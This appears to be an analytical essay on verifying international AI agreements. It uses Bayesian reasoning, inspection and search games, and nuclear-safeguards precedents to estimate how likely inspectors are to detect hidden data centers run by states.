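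Let b be the chance that a hidden facility, if one exists, is in a blind spot. The search always misses such a facility. Otherwise, with probability 1 − b, each pass has an independent chance d of finding it, and n passes all miss it with probability (1 − d)^n. Adding the two cases gives

miss probability after n passes = b + (1 − b)(1 − d)^n

Suppose b is the probability that a hidden facility is one that every pass would miss, and d is the probability that a single pass detects any other facility. The probability that n passes all miss a facility is then b + (1 − b)(1 − d)^n. More passes shrink the second term toward zero but don't change the first, so the posterior odds never fall below the prior odds multiplied by b. With a prior of 20%, a d of 50% and a b of 10%, five clean passes leave a 3.1% probability that a hidden facility exists, and no number of further passes can bring it below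 2.4%. If the passes were fully independent, with a 50% chance of detecting any facility, five would leave 0.8%.

The inspectors may not notice that their work has become less useful. After five clean passes in this example, any facility that exists has a 78% chance of being in the blind spot. A sixth pass then has only an 11% chance of finding it, although the inspectors would still calculate a 50% detection probability from their records.

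Repeated clean inspections alone can lower the probability of a hidden data center from 20% to 1% only if the blind spot b, the chance that inspections would always miss an existing one, is below about 4%. A government that suspects a larger blind spot can reasonably remain unpersuaded by any number of clean inspections. The same problem arose over Iraq in 2002 and 2003.

Ordinary tests of a search method do not measure b well. Even if searchers find all 20 test sites, the miss probability could still be as high as 14%, and one round of testing cannot show whether repeat searches would miss the same sites. Searching the same test sites twice helps. Suppose searchers find 12 of 20 concealed sites on the first attempt. If their misses are independent, they should find about five of the remaining eight on the second. If they find none, most of the eight are probably in a blind spot.

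### When the detection probability is unknown

Uncertainty about d has a similar effect. Suppose that d is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, which describes a search method that nobody has tested. The chance that all n passes miss a facility is then the average of (1 − d)^n over that range:

∫₀¹ (1 − d)^n dd = 1/(n + 1)

The average value of d is 50%, so the first clean pass has the same effect as one with a known d of 50%. Later passes have less effect, because if a facility exists and earlier passes missed it, the method is probably worse than average. The second pass then has a one in three chance of finding the facility, the third one in four, and the tenth one in eleven.

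| Clean passes | Posterior if passes are independent (d = 50%) | Posterior with a 10% blind spot (d = 50% otherwise) | Posterior if d could be anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 12% | 11% |
| 2 | 5.9% | 7.5% | 7.7% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 5.0% | 5.9% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 3.1% | 4.0% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| 100 | practically zero | 2.4% | 0.2% |

All three columns start from a prior of 20%. The probability in the last column can keep falling toward zero, because the model gives no probability to a d of exactly zero, but it falls slowly. It takes 24 clean passes to reach 1%, compared with five when d is known to be 50%.

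Putting an average value of d into the formula for independent passes overstates what several passes show, unless d is certain. Testing makes the error smaller. After 20 successes in 20 trials, Laplace's rule gives a 4.5% chance that one search misses a facility. Squaring that gives 0.2% for two searches, but the correct average is 0.4%. That calculation still assumes the method works equally well on every facility, so it doesn't account for blind spots.

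### Visits to listed sites

Inspectorates can accumulate clean visits quickly. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in 2024 at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. An AI inspectorate of that size could report thousands of clean visits to declared data centers, but those visits would provide little evidence about undeclared ones.

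The sampling arithmetic of nuclear safeguards shows why. Inspectors cannot measure every container of uranium, so they check a random sample. As Bevill, Krieger and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*, explain, the IAEA's detection probability is usually the chance of identifying at least one falsified item among those the state declared, assuming that the state has diverted roughly enough material for one bomb. If r of N declared items are falsified and inspectors check n at random, the chance that they pick none of the falsified ones is

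C(N − r, n) / C(N, n)

where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from N. Inspectors may also pick a falsified item and fail to measure the difference, so the full calculation includes the accuracy of their instruments.

Bevill and colleagues analyze an invented but realistic enrichment plant with 1,800 cylinders of uranium, of which inspectors measure 137. The state's best plan is to take a little material from the depleted uranium and nearly everything from a single cylinder of enriched uranium. Inspectors have a 2.6% chance of catching the theft of depleted uranium. They measure 44 of the 500 enriched cylinders, so they have an 8.8% chance of catching the theft of enriched uranium. The chance of missing both is 0.974 × 0.912, or 88.8%, so the chance of catching at least one is 11.2%.

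The same method would work for declared data centers. Suppose a state declares 200, and inspectors choose 40 at random each year. If one of the 200 is breaking the rules, the inspectors have a 20% chance of visiting it in any given year and a 67% chance of visiting it at least once in five years. If five are breaking the rules, the inspectors have a 68% chance of visiting at least one of them in the first year. But they have no chance of selecting a secret 201st data center, because they choose only from the declared ones. If the probability that a secret data center exists was 20% before the inspections, it would still be 20% after visits to all 200 declared sites.

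Visits in which inspectors count the chips and confirm that none have left are a partial exception, because they rule out one source of chips for a hidden facility. But repeating the count on a hundred more visits would add very little.

The IAEA treats the two problems separately. Its safeguards glossary lists finding undeclared material and activities anywhere in a state as a different objective from checking declared material. It also distinguishes the correctness of a state's declaration from its completeness.

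Measuring success is much harder for the second problem. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* found that the IAEA's formula for how many declared items to check comes within three items of the exact answer in all relevant cases. No comparable formula exists for undeclared facilities. Listner, Canty and colleagues, in *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*, a paper for an IAEA conference in 2014, write that experts had considered such estimates impossible, because a secret plant could be anywhere and nobody knew which clues would reveal it. They propose four methods:

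- Assume that the miss probability is the same as at declared facilities, about 10% when inspectors use every available measure. This is simple, but Listner and colleagues concede that it is almost impossible to validate.
- List the clues that a secret plant would probably produce, and simulate how often analysts would raise an alarm. This requires a prior.
- Divide the number of past violations that inspectors missed by the total number of violations. There are few cases, and nobody can count violations that are still secret.
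- Estimate the chance of an error at each of five stages of intelligence work: planning, collecting, processing, analyzing and passing on the results.

The last method seems the most useful for data centers because it shows where a search could fail. For example, if each of five independent stages has a 5% chance of failing, the overall chance of a miss is 23%. It also helps to separate chance errors from blind spots. An analyst who overlooks one photograph may notice the next, but if the planners left out a province, every pass will miss it until they change the plan.

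### Results that are too clean

An extra clean inspection can raise the probability of a hidden facility, although in the cases so far it has only lowered it or left it unchanged. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) studies what happens when a series of results all agree but the process that produced them might have failed.

One of their examples comes from cryptography. Computers often check whether a number is prime by repeating a test that wrongly passes a non-prime at most a quarter of the time. After k rounds, the chance of accepting a non-prime should be 4^(−k). But a memory error might make the program accept every number. If the chance of that is f, the true figure is

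f + (1 − f) × 4^(−k)

This is the blind-spot formula with f in place of b. Gunn and colleagues put f at about 2.6 × 10^(−13) for a program that has been in memory for a month. About 21 rounds of testing bring the other term down to that level, and further rounds achieve almost nothing.

Confidence levels off in that example, but in a police line-up it can fall as more witnesses agree. Gunn and colleagues use experimental data in which a witness picks a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. They then suppose that 1% of line-ups are so biased that each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. Starting from 50%, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94% after three unanimous witnesses and drops below 60% after ten. Ten witnesses would almost never agree in a fair line-up, even about a guilty suspect, so their agreement mostly suggests that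 the line-up was biased. They find similar reasoning in ancient Jewish law, under which a defendant was acquitted if all 23 judges on the court voted to condemn him.

The two examples differ in how surprising agreement is. A prime number passes every round of its test, so a long run of passes is expected, whereas witnesses in a fair line-up often disagree. Clean inspections are like the prime test if a search of a country with no hidden data center always finds nothing. But a satellite survey that works properly will sometimes flag a cryptocurrency mine or a cold-storage warehouse, so one that never flags anything may not be working.

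In an invented example, a working survey has a 50% chance per pass of flagging a hidden facility and, separately, a 30% chance of flagging something innocent. There is a 5% chance that the survey is broken and never flags anything. If the prior probability of a hidden facility is 20%, it falls to 5.5% after four passes with no flags. It then rises to 14% after ten and approaches 20% again as the clean passes continue, because the analyst becomes nearly certain that the survey never worked.

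The probability could even end up above 20%. Gunn and colleagues point out that a failure can be evidence if it is more common under one hypothesis. If the survey is three times as likely to be broken when a state has a hidden data center, perhaps because the state has tampered with it, an endless run without flags would raise the probability to 43%.

Inspectors should keep records of the innocent sites they flagged and cleared, because these are some of the best evidence that the search was working. An official might otherwise leave them out of a report because they look like mistakes.

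### How independent are the six layers?

A verifier can also combine different methods. Baker and colleagues describe six "largely independent" layers of verification. The three technical layers are security features in AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programs, staff interviews, and national intelligence.

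A layer here means a set of similar methods that could verify a whole agreement without help from the other layers. An analyst can multiply the six layers' miss probabilities together only if their failures are statistically independent, which does not follow from each layer being able to work alone. For hidden facilities in particular, several layers could fail for the same reason.

| Layers | How they would counter a hidden facility | What could defeat them |
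|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips refuse to run unapproved work | Older chips without the features, or flaws in the features |
| The two layers of external devices | Inspectors track chips from factory to disposal, or lock servers in tamper-proof enclosures | Chips and servers that left the factory before tracking began and that nobody has found |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Staff report the facility or give it away | A small, loyal and closely watched staff |
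| National intelligence | Agencies recruit sources, intercept messages and hack computers | The same small staff, plus good communications security |

Old chips are a weakness of all three technical layers. Baker and colleagues partly acknowledge this, noting that existing chips would be a challenge to track. They also note that locking chips works only after someone has located the chip factories and perhaps the older data centers, probably with satellite images and human sources, so it is only partly redundant with the other layers.

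The three personnel layers all depend on people talking. Baker and colleagues say a state could weaken them by using a small group of carefully vetted people. Published lists of core contributors to well-known AI models range from 85 people for GPT-4 to 712 for Gemini, but a secret project might need fewer as AI takes over more engineering work. A small, vetted staff would hinder intelligence agencies somewhat less because they can also intercept messages and break into computers.

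Shared weaknesses can have a large effect. In the illustration below, each layer on its own has a 50% chance of revealing a hidden facility. In the second and third rows, there is a 20% chance that the facility uses only old chips, which defeats all the technical layers, and a 20% chance that it has a small, loyal staff, which defeats all the personnel layers.

| How the layers fail | Chance that all six miss | Posterior from a prior of 20% |
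|---|---|---|
| All six are independent | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| Old chips and loyal staff occur independently | 5.9% | 1.4% |
| Old chips and loyal staff always occur together | 20% | 4.8% |

The truth is probably between the last two rows. A state that planned ahead would have good reason both to stockpile chips before the agreement and to choose its staff carefully.

Baker and colleagues reasonably reply that avoiding one layer can expose a state to another. Tampering with chips takes engineers, who might talk. A state could hide a data center from satellites by building it underwater, but few companies know how to do that, and their employees might talk too. When this happens, two layers can miss fewer facilities than they would if they were independent. Suppose that satellites and whistleblowers each find half of all hidden facilities, but whistleblowers find 60% of those that satellites miss.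 The chance that both miss a facility is then 20% instead of 25%.

This reply is strongest for large facilities, which need many workers and suppliers. It is weaker in the early years of an agreement, because many of the technical systems have yet to be built or tested. The three personnel layers need the least preparation, so a verifier might begin with only those, and a small, loyal staff could defeat all three.

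### Another pass or a new method

A new method is most valuable when it does not fail for the same reasons as the old one. Satellite images, aerial photography and electricity records all work less well on smaller facilities, as Koopmanschap and Barten found, and so do informants and company documents. Adding aerial photography or electricity records to satellite images therefore helps less than it may seem to.

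Suppose a hidden facility is equally likely to be large or small, and two methods each find 90% of large facilities and 10% of small ones. Each method finds half of all facilities, so an analyst who assumed independence would put the chance that both miss at 25%. The correct figure is 41%, the average of 1% for large facilities and 81% for small ones. With a prior of 20%, the posterior is 9.3% instead of 5.9%. Analysts can avoid this error by multiplying miss probabilities within each size range before averaging across ranges. They still have to check for other shared causes, such as a region that neither method covers.

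When a search has a blind spot, even a weak new method can be better than repeating a strong one. In the earlier example with a 10% blind spot, five clean passes leave a 3.1% probability of a hidden facility. The table compares a sixth pass with new methods that work equally well inside and outside the blind spot.

| Next step, if it also finds nothing | Chance of finding a facility that exists | Posterior |
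|---|---|---|
| A sixth pass with the old method | 11% | 2.8% |
| A new method with d = 20% | 20% | 2.5% |
| A new method with d = 50% | 50% | 1.6% |

Blackwell's rule ranks searches by their chance of success per unit of cost. Under this rule, the new method with d = 50% is worth choosing even if it costs four times as much as a sixth pass. After ten clean passes, an eleventh has only about a 0.4% chance of finding a facility, and the new method is the better choice even if it costs 100 times as much.

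## Allowing for an opponent who hides in response to the search

A detection probability (d) measured on passive targets such as shipwrecks, which don't respond to the search, is too high for a data center that a government wants to hide. Some passive targets are in places that are easy to search. A government can study how inspectors work, avoid those places, and choose a size and type of building that are harder to detect. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, considered the same problem for weapons, where the inspected side may tamper with the items from which inspectors draw their sample.

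Game theory deals with decisions like these, in which each side's best choice depends on the other's. It can show how far d falls when the other side chooses where to hide, and how inspections affect whether that side cheats at all.

### Three sites and one search

In an invented example, a hidden facility could be at site A, B or C. Searching the right site finds it 90% of the time at A, 60% at B and 30% at C, and inspectors have time to search only one site. If the facility were equally likely to be at each site, they should search A, and d would be 90%/3, or 30%.

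A government that expected the inspectors to search A would build somewhere else, and d would fall to zero. If the inspectors switched to B, the government could go back to A. Each side could exploit a fixed choice by the other, so both have to be unpredictable.

The government's best plan is to choose its site at random, with probabilities that make every search equally unpromising. If h is the probability of each site and v is the resulting chance of detection, then

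0.9h(A) = 0.6h(B) = 0.3h(C) = v

The three probabilities add up to 1, so

v = 1 / (1/0.9 + 1/0.6 + 1/0.3) = 16.4%

The government should therefore use site A with probability 18%, B with 27% and C with 55%. The inspectors then have a 16.4% chance of success whichever site they search.

The inspectors can guarantee themselves the same figure by searching A, B and C with those same probabilities. If the facility is at A, they have about an 18% chance of searching there and a 90% chance of finding it if they do, which again gives 16.4%. The result is the same for B and C. They search C most often because a search there is least likely to succeed, so the facility would otherwise be safest there. Since the inspectors can guarantee at least 16.4% and the government can hold them to it, this is the game's minimax value.

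| How the government chooses a site | What the inspectors do | Detection probability | Posterior from a prior of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random, each site equally likely | Search A | 30% | 14.9% |
| To minimize detection | Choose at random (18%, 27%, 55%) | 16.4% | 17.3% |
| Knowing that they will search A | Search A | 0% | 20% |

The value v depends heavily on the easiest hiding place. If the government could also use a site D, where a search works only 5% of the time, v would fall to 3.8%, and a failed search would lower a prior of 20% only to 19.4%. Even perfect sensors at A would then raise v by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

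### Searching more than once

A second search helps, but the government's choice of site still matters. If the inspectors could make two searches among the original three sites, searching A and then B would give them a 50% chance of finding a randomly placed facility. Against a government that chose its site well, they would have only a 32% chance. If both searches failed, a prior of 20% would fall to 11.1% in the first case and 14.5% in the second.

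*Optimal Pure Strategies for a Discrete Search Game* (Bui, Lidbetter and Lin, 2023) studies searches that continue until they succeed, against a hider who wants to make the search last as long as possible. If the hider chooses each site with a probability proportional to the time a search takes there divided by its chance of success, all the sites are equally attractive to the searcher at the start. They may not stay equally attractive as the search goes on, so this plan isn't always optimal. No general formula for the best plan is known, but *Computing Optimal Strategies for a Search Game in Discrete Locations* (Clarkson and Lin, 2023) gives an algorithm that calculates it to any desired accuracy.

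Clarkson and Lin also use an older result about a hider who can move after every failed search. In the three-site example, such a hider could make the search last 6.1 attempts on average. A hider who had to stay put could make it last at least 3.3 attempts on average by always hiding at C, but no more than 6.1. A finished data center is hard to move, but a government might be able to ship its chips to another building. Inspectors would then have to return to sites they had already cleared.

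Officials may be reluctant to choose sites by lottery. Bui and colleagues note that random decisions are hard to justify in military operations, where lives may be at stake. They show that a single coin toss sometimes provides enough randomness. If all the sites are identical, inspectors can list them, toss a coin to decide whether to search the list forwards or backwards, and repeat that order until they succeed.

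When each search has a 50% chance of success, inspectors don't need to randomize. For three identical sites, they can search C, B, A once and then repeat A, B, C. The average time to detection is the same for every site, so a government that learned the sequence in advance would gain nothing when choosing where to build. It would gain a lot if it could move its chips during the search. At high detection probabilities, no fixed sequence works as well as randomizing, because the hider can avoid the site that is searched first.

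### Inspection games

Hider-seeker games assume that there is something to hide, while inspection games also include the decision whether to cheat. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the study of inspection games to work on arms control in the 1960s. The field has since spread to auditing and environmental monitoring.

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) uses payoffs that suit an arms treaty. As in the earlier model of deterrence, a state gains G if it cheats undetected and loses L if inspectors catch it. Both sides get zero if the state complies. The inspectors lose something if they detect a violation, because the treaty has failed to prevent it, and lose more if they miss one. They would therefore rather deter cheating than detect it.

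If inspections cost money, neither side can safely stick to one choice. Inspectors who expected compliance would not inspect, and a state that expected no inspection would cheat. In the equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its own plan, the inspectors choose at random whether to inspect and the state chooses at random whether to cheat.

Avenhaus uses the example of ticket inspection on public transport in Munich. Passengers are indifferent between paying and dodging when the chance of a check equals the fare divided by the fine. With an invented fare of €2 and a fine of €40, that chance is 5%. The transport company is indifferent about checking when the share of fare dodgers equals the cost of checking one passenger divided by the fine. If a check costs €1, that share is 2.5%, and fines exactly cover the cost of the inspectors.

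The real system checked passengers about as often as predicted, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that fines covered only about half of what the inspectors cost. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because habitual fare dodgers recognized the inspectors before they could check tickets. The same could happen under an AI agreement, where an inspection rate that is sufficient in theory would not deter a state that can tell when inspectors are coming.

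In a treaty version with invented numbers, the state's penalty for being caught (L) is four times its gain from cheating undetected (G), and an inspection has an 80% chance of finding a hidden facility. The state is indifferent between cheating and complying when its overall chance of being caught if it cheats is 20%, so the inspectors should inspect 25% of the time. If catching a cheat is worth 12.5 times the cost of an inspection, the state cheats 10% of the time. Doubling the penalty would lower the inspection rate to 14% but leave the cheating rate at 10%, because the cheating rate depends on the inspectors' payoffs, not the state's.

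### Running out of inspections

In Dresher's 1962 game, the inspectors have a fixed number of inspections to use over several periods. The state sees each inspection and can choose one period in which to cheat. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2014) extended the game to several violations and found formulas for the best strategies. The table applies these formulas to a year of four quarters with one intended violation, again with L four times G.

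| Inspections available for the year | Chance of an inspection in the first quarter | State's average gain, as a share of G |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 38% |
| 2 | 18% | 8% |
| 3 | 20% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 100% | 0% |

Inspectors with a single inspection should give each of the first three quarters a 12.5% chance of being inspected and the last quarter a 62.5% chance. They hold the inspection back because the state can cheat freely once they have used it. The chance that they use it before the last quarter is 37.5%, which is also the state's average gain.

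A treaty that allows a fixed number of inspections per year therefore has a weakness, however good the inspections are. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could instead set an overall frequency of inspections and use a public randomizing device. The state would then never know that it was safe from inspection, because inspectors would have the same chance of visiting every quarter, whatever had happened before.

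Von Stengel also proves that the inspectors' best plan doesn't depend on how many violations the state intends. They can therefore follow it even though, in practice, they wouldn't know whether the state had already cheated in a quarter when they didn't inspect.

However, in the model, only an inspection in the same period can catch a violation. That is reasonable for a short, unreported training run on declared chips, but too pessimistic about finding a hidden building, which a later inspection could still detect.

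### Announcing the odds

Inspectors can do better if they publicly commit to an inspection rate. In the treaty example, they could announce a 26% probability of inspection but keep the dates secret. That probability is just above the level at which cheating stops being worthwhile, so the state should comply all the time instead of 90% of the time.

The announcement works only if the state believes it. Once the state is complying, each inspection costs money and finds nothing, so the inspectors are tempted to stop. Von Stengel suggests deciding whether to inspect with a roulette wheel or similar device whose odds both sides can verify. Maschler (1966) first analyzed this kind of commitment in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game*. He pointed out that the inspected side can't respond with a threat of its own, because it has already promised to comply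 and cannot openly say that it will cheat.

Deterrence still requires d to be greater than G/(G + L), but d now has to include the chance that inspectors come at all. If inspectors come a quarter of the time and have an 80% chance of success when they do, d is only 20%.

Inspectors responsible for two states also have to decide whether to divide their resources. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* finds that they should spread their effort over both states if each extra unit adds less to the chance of detection than the one before, and concentrate on one state, chosen at random, if each adds more. Suppose a full team would catch a cheat 40% of the time and half a team only 10%. Sending the full team to a randomly chosen state would give a cheat in either state a 20% chance of being caught, twice the chance if the team were split between them.

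### The covert adversary

Cryptographers have a similar model, called a covert adversary, which is willing to cheat but not if it is too likely to get caught. Aumann and Lindell (2010) defined it in *Security Against Covert Adversaries* and considered it realistic for business and diplomacy. It falls between two traditional assumptions about the participants in a joint computation. One is that they will follow the rules, though they might try to learn each other's secrets. The other is that they might do anything, and protecting against that takes a lot of computation.

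Their guarantee uses a number called the deterrence factor, ε. If a way of cheating would succeed with probability p, the honest participants must have at least an εp chance of detecting it. In one of their methods, one participant prepares several scrambled copies of a computation, and the other opens all but one to check them. Three copies, together with a similar safeguard for the inputs, give an ε of 50%, and ten give about 90%. Aumann and Lindell stress that cheating can still succeed. They assume only that a cheat weighs the risk of detection against the benefit, so it may still accept the risk.

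Proposals for monitoring AI chips use this model. Cankaya's 2026 working paper for MIRI, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes devices that would record digital fingerprints of the data entering and leaving a declared data center. A verifier could then choose records at random and check them against the original data. Cankaya argues that sampling is enough because a covert attacker has to succeed every time, whereas one who doesn't mind discovery can keep trying. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* makes the same assumption about the data center's owner.

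A cheat can choose how much to cheat as well as where, and sampling is much less likely to catch a small amount of cheating. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a proposal for auditing commercial AI services, calculates that checking 1% of 1,000 blocks of computation would catch a provider who had tampered with 100 of them about 65% of the time. A provider who had tampered with only one block would be caught 1% of the time.

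There are several reasons to doubt that the model would work as well for hidden data centers:

- **It covers only declared chips.** *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which describes a related monitoring system, says that undeclared compute is fully outside its scope. Strict monitoring of declared sites could even make a hidden one more attractive.
- **A state can blame a malfunction.** Cankaya acknowledges that a failed check might come from a hardware error, and that deterrence weakens if a cheat can use this as an excuse. If a state expected to explain away half of all detections, a d of 30% would deter it no more than a d of 15%. Cankaya's remedy is to test the system for typical errors and agree in advance on how to investigate alarms.
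- **A caught cheat may keep the gain.** Aumann and Lindell compare this to letting a bank robber keep the money. If inspectors find a data center after it has trained a powerful model, its owner may still have a copy. Cheating then pays unless dL is greater than G. With L four times G, the necessary d rises from 20% to 25%. If L is smaller than G, no detection probability is high enough.

Cankaya also notes that a state could secretly test attacks on a copy of the monitoring system and use only the reliable ones. Cankaya thinks this would still be difficult, because an attack would have to get past every layer of defense at once. But rehearsal makes a failed search weaker evidence that no hidden data center exists, because the states that go ahead are the ones that have found a way to escape detection.

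Suppose that a state has a 20% chance of discovering a hiding method that reduces d to 5%, and that d is otherwise 60%. The state will build a facility only if d is below 20%. An analyst who used the average d of 49% with a 20% prior would get a posterior of 11%. But the state builds only when d is 5%, so the correct posterior is 19%.

### Do states play equilibrium strategies?

A government seems unlikely to choose the site of a secret data center by lottery, with a probability of exactly 55% for site C. Bui and colleagues describe the implausibility of such randomizing as a major criticism of game theory. In equilibrium, each side does equally well with any of the options it randomizes among, so it has no obvious reason to get the proportions right.

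One answer, attributed to the economist John Harsanyi, is that nobody has to randomize deliberately. Each government has small private reasons for preferring one site to another, such as a trusted local official or a spare power line. The choice is effectively random to inspectors who don't know these reasons.

If inspectors search the three sites with probabilities of 18%, 27% and 55%, they have a 16.4% chance of finding the facility, whether the government chooses its hiding place cleverly, carelessly or out of habit. An analyst can therefore use 16.4% as a floor on the chance of detection without any theory of how governments behave.

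Always searching A would find the facility 30% of the time if the government chose its site at random, but would never find it if the government avoids A. It therefore beats the guaranteed 16.4% only if inspectors are more than 55% sure that the government chose its site without considering the search. They might be that confident about a facility built before anyone proposed an agreement, but it would be rash to assume the same of one built afterwards.

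The floor also holds only if inspectors know every possible hiding place and the chance of success at each, and if the government cannot learn which site they have drawn. If there is a fourth site they have never considered, the true floor is zero.

Avenhaus reports a different complaint from arms control officials, who object that analysts always assume a state might break a treaty it has ratified. The reply is that an analyst can't show that complying is in a state's interest without working out what would happen if the state cheated.

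### Clean results when inspections deter

When inspections deter cheating, the prior depends on the inspection program. In the illustration below, 70% of states would never build a hidden facility, 25% would build one if they thought the chance of detection was below 20%, and 5% would build one regardless.

| Actual detection probability | What the state believes it is | Prior | Posterior after a negative finding |
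|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 30% | 28% |
| 25% | 25% | 5% | 3.8% |
| 50% | 50% | 5% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 10% | 30% | 18% |
| 10% | 50% | 5% | 4.5% |

Raising d from 10% to 25% lowers the posterior from 28% to 3.8%, almost entirely because fewer states cheat. Once d is above the threshold, doubling it to 50% makes much less difference.

The bottom two rows show why the state's beliefs about the search matter. A search with a 50% chance of success leaves an 18% probability of a hidden facility if the state underestimated the search. A poor search that the state overestimates leaves only a 4.5% probability, but that reassurance disappears if the state discovers how poor the search is. Intelligence agencies therefore face a tradeoff when deciding whether to reveal a secret detection method, because revealing it helps deter states that had not known about it but helps a determined state avoid it.

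Analysts also have to avoid counting deterrence twice. The historical 3% rate of cheating among members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty comes from states that were already under inspection. Analysts who start from that rate shouldn't lower it again to account for deterrence, unless the new inspections are likely to deter more cheating than the old ones did.

A long series of clean results can also tempt governments to spend less on inspections. Suppose that inspectors in the example above have a 25% chance each year of finding an existing facility, independently of earlier years. After ten clean years, the probability of a hidden facility is about 0.3%. If the government then announces cuts that reduce d to 10%, the states that were complying only out of fear start building, and the probability rises to about 27%. The ten clean years were good evidence that no facility existed while the inspections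 continued, but the government could not learn from them which states would have complied without inspections.

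## Counting the chances of detection over a covert project's life

The owner of a hidden data center has to acquire chips, construct or convert a building, connect power, assemble a staff, run the machines and eventually use the results. Searchers may notice signs of the project at any stage, but some stages are much more conspicuous than others. An analyst can combine the chances of detection at each stage to estimate how likely searchers are to find the project at all, and how likely they are to find it soon enough.

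### What each stage exposes

| Stage | What others may notice | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring chips | Large orders, odd shipping routes, payments | Sellers, banks, customs officers, undercover investigators |
| Building | Earthworks, deliveries, cooling equipment | Satellite analysts, contractors, suppliers |
| Connecting power | New lines, substations or generators | Utilities, satellite analysts |
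| Staffing | Specialists who change jobs or stop publishing | Colleagues, interviewers, intelligence agencies |
| Running | Heat, steady power use, repairs, messages | Technicians, agencies that intercept communications |
| Using the results | Unexplained scientific, economic or military advances | Rival governments, researchers |

Acquisition involves many outsiders. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers American export controls, has issued guidance to help companies recognize schemes for diverting advanced chips. Scher and colleagues suggest sting operations against people who trade unmonitored chips. Later stages involve technicians who install cooling equipment, vendors and data center operators, whom inspectors could interview.

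Power is a less reliable clue, because a state might generate its own. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts, while 100,000 H100s would draw about 130 megawatts.

Detection at the last stage may come too late to help. Baker and colleagues note that the effects of a forbidden AI system might not be evident until it had caused harm or given its owner an unfair advantage. An owner who used the system only for internal AI research could delay those effects further.

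A project that needs few chips would avoid most of this exposure. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites work finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. Scher therefore expects covert AI research to be harder to detect than past weapons programs.

### Hazard rates and survival

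The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that searchers detect a project they have not yet detected. If the chances in successive years are h₁, h₂ and so on, a project stays hidden for n years with probability

S = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ)

If the rate h(t) changes continuously, the formula becomes S = exp(−∫h(t)dt).

In the invented example below, the owner acquires chips and builds the site in the first two years, then runs it for three.

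| Year | Chance of detection if still hidden | Share of all projects caught that year | Share caught so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 20% | 14% | 44% |
| 3 | 10% | 5.6% | 50% |
| 4 | 10% | 5.0% | 55% |
| 5 | 10% | 4.5% | 59% |

The chance of detecting the project over its life is 59%, and 44 of those percentage points come in the first two years. Adding the yearly chances would give 80%, which is too high because searchers can catch a project only once.

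The start date of monitoring therefore matters a great deal. If the project was already running when the agreement took effect, searchers would have missed the two years when detection was most likely and would have only a 27% chance of catching it in the next three. Three years without a detection would then lower a prior of 20% to 15%, while five years that covered the whole project would lower it to 9%.

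The detection rates in the formula must be those for projects that have not yet been detected. If some projects are in a shared blind spot, these rates fall over time, because those projects make up a growing share of the ones still undetected.

### How long nuclear projects stayed hidden

Three secret nuclear sites give some idea of realistic rates.

| Site | Construction began | Exposed | How |
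|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant | About 2001 | August 2002 | An Iranian opposition group announced it |
| Fordow, a second Iranian enrichment plant | About 2006 | September 2009 | Western intelligence agencies found it, and Iran told the IAEA shortly before they went public |
| Al Kibar, a Syrian reactor | About 2001 | Spring 2007 | Israeli and American intelligence obtained photographs from inside |

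All three came to light before they began operating, which fits the idea that construction is the riskiest period, though Al Kibar was nearly finished. American analysts had already seen the building in satellite images but could not tell what it was, because Syria had disguised it. They identified it from the photographs taken inside, and Israel bombed the site that September.

These sites stayed hidden for roughly one, three and six years, so there were three discoveries in ten project-years. That suggests a hazard rate of 0.3 per year, or a 26% chance of discovery in any one year. The estimate is fragile because it includes only sites that someone found. Adding a single undiscovered project that ran for 20 years would cut the yearly chance to under 10%.

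The dates are also uncertain at both ends. Iran later acknowledged that its centrifuge program began in 1985, so the program behind Natanz stayed hidden for about 17 years, longer than the plant itself did. Intelligence agencies were watching Fordow before anyone announced it, so the public date overstates how long they took to find it. An international inspectorate might take longer. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies instead of discovering them itself.

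Insiders have exposed several closely guarded weapons programs. A senior scientist who defected in 1989 described the Soviet biological weapons program to the British. The National Academies call human intelligence the surest way to locate a secret store of nuclear weapons or material. They cite Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who publicized Israel's nuclear work, and note that even Iraq and North Korea have had high-level defectors.

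### Estimating leaks from the number of staff

In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), the physicist David Robert Grimes modeled how quickly secrets leak to ask whether commonly alleged conspiracies, such as a faked Moon landing, could have stayed secret for so long. An analyst can use the same model to estimate how likely a hidden data center's staff are to expose it.

Each of N people who know the secret has a small chance p per year of giving it away, deliberately or by accident. If they act independently, the hazard rate is

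Φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

and the chance of exposure by time t is 1 − exp(−∫Φdt). *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, a later application of the model, sets out both formulas.

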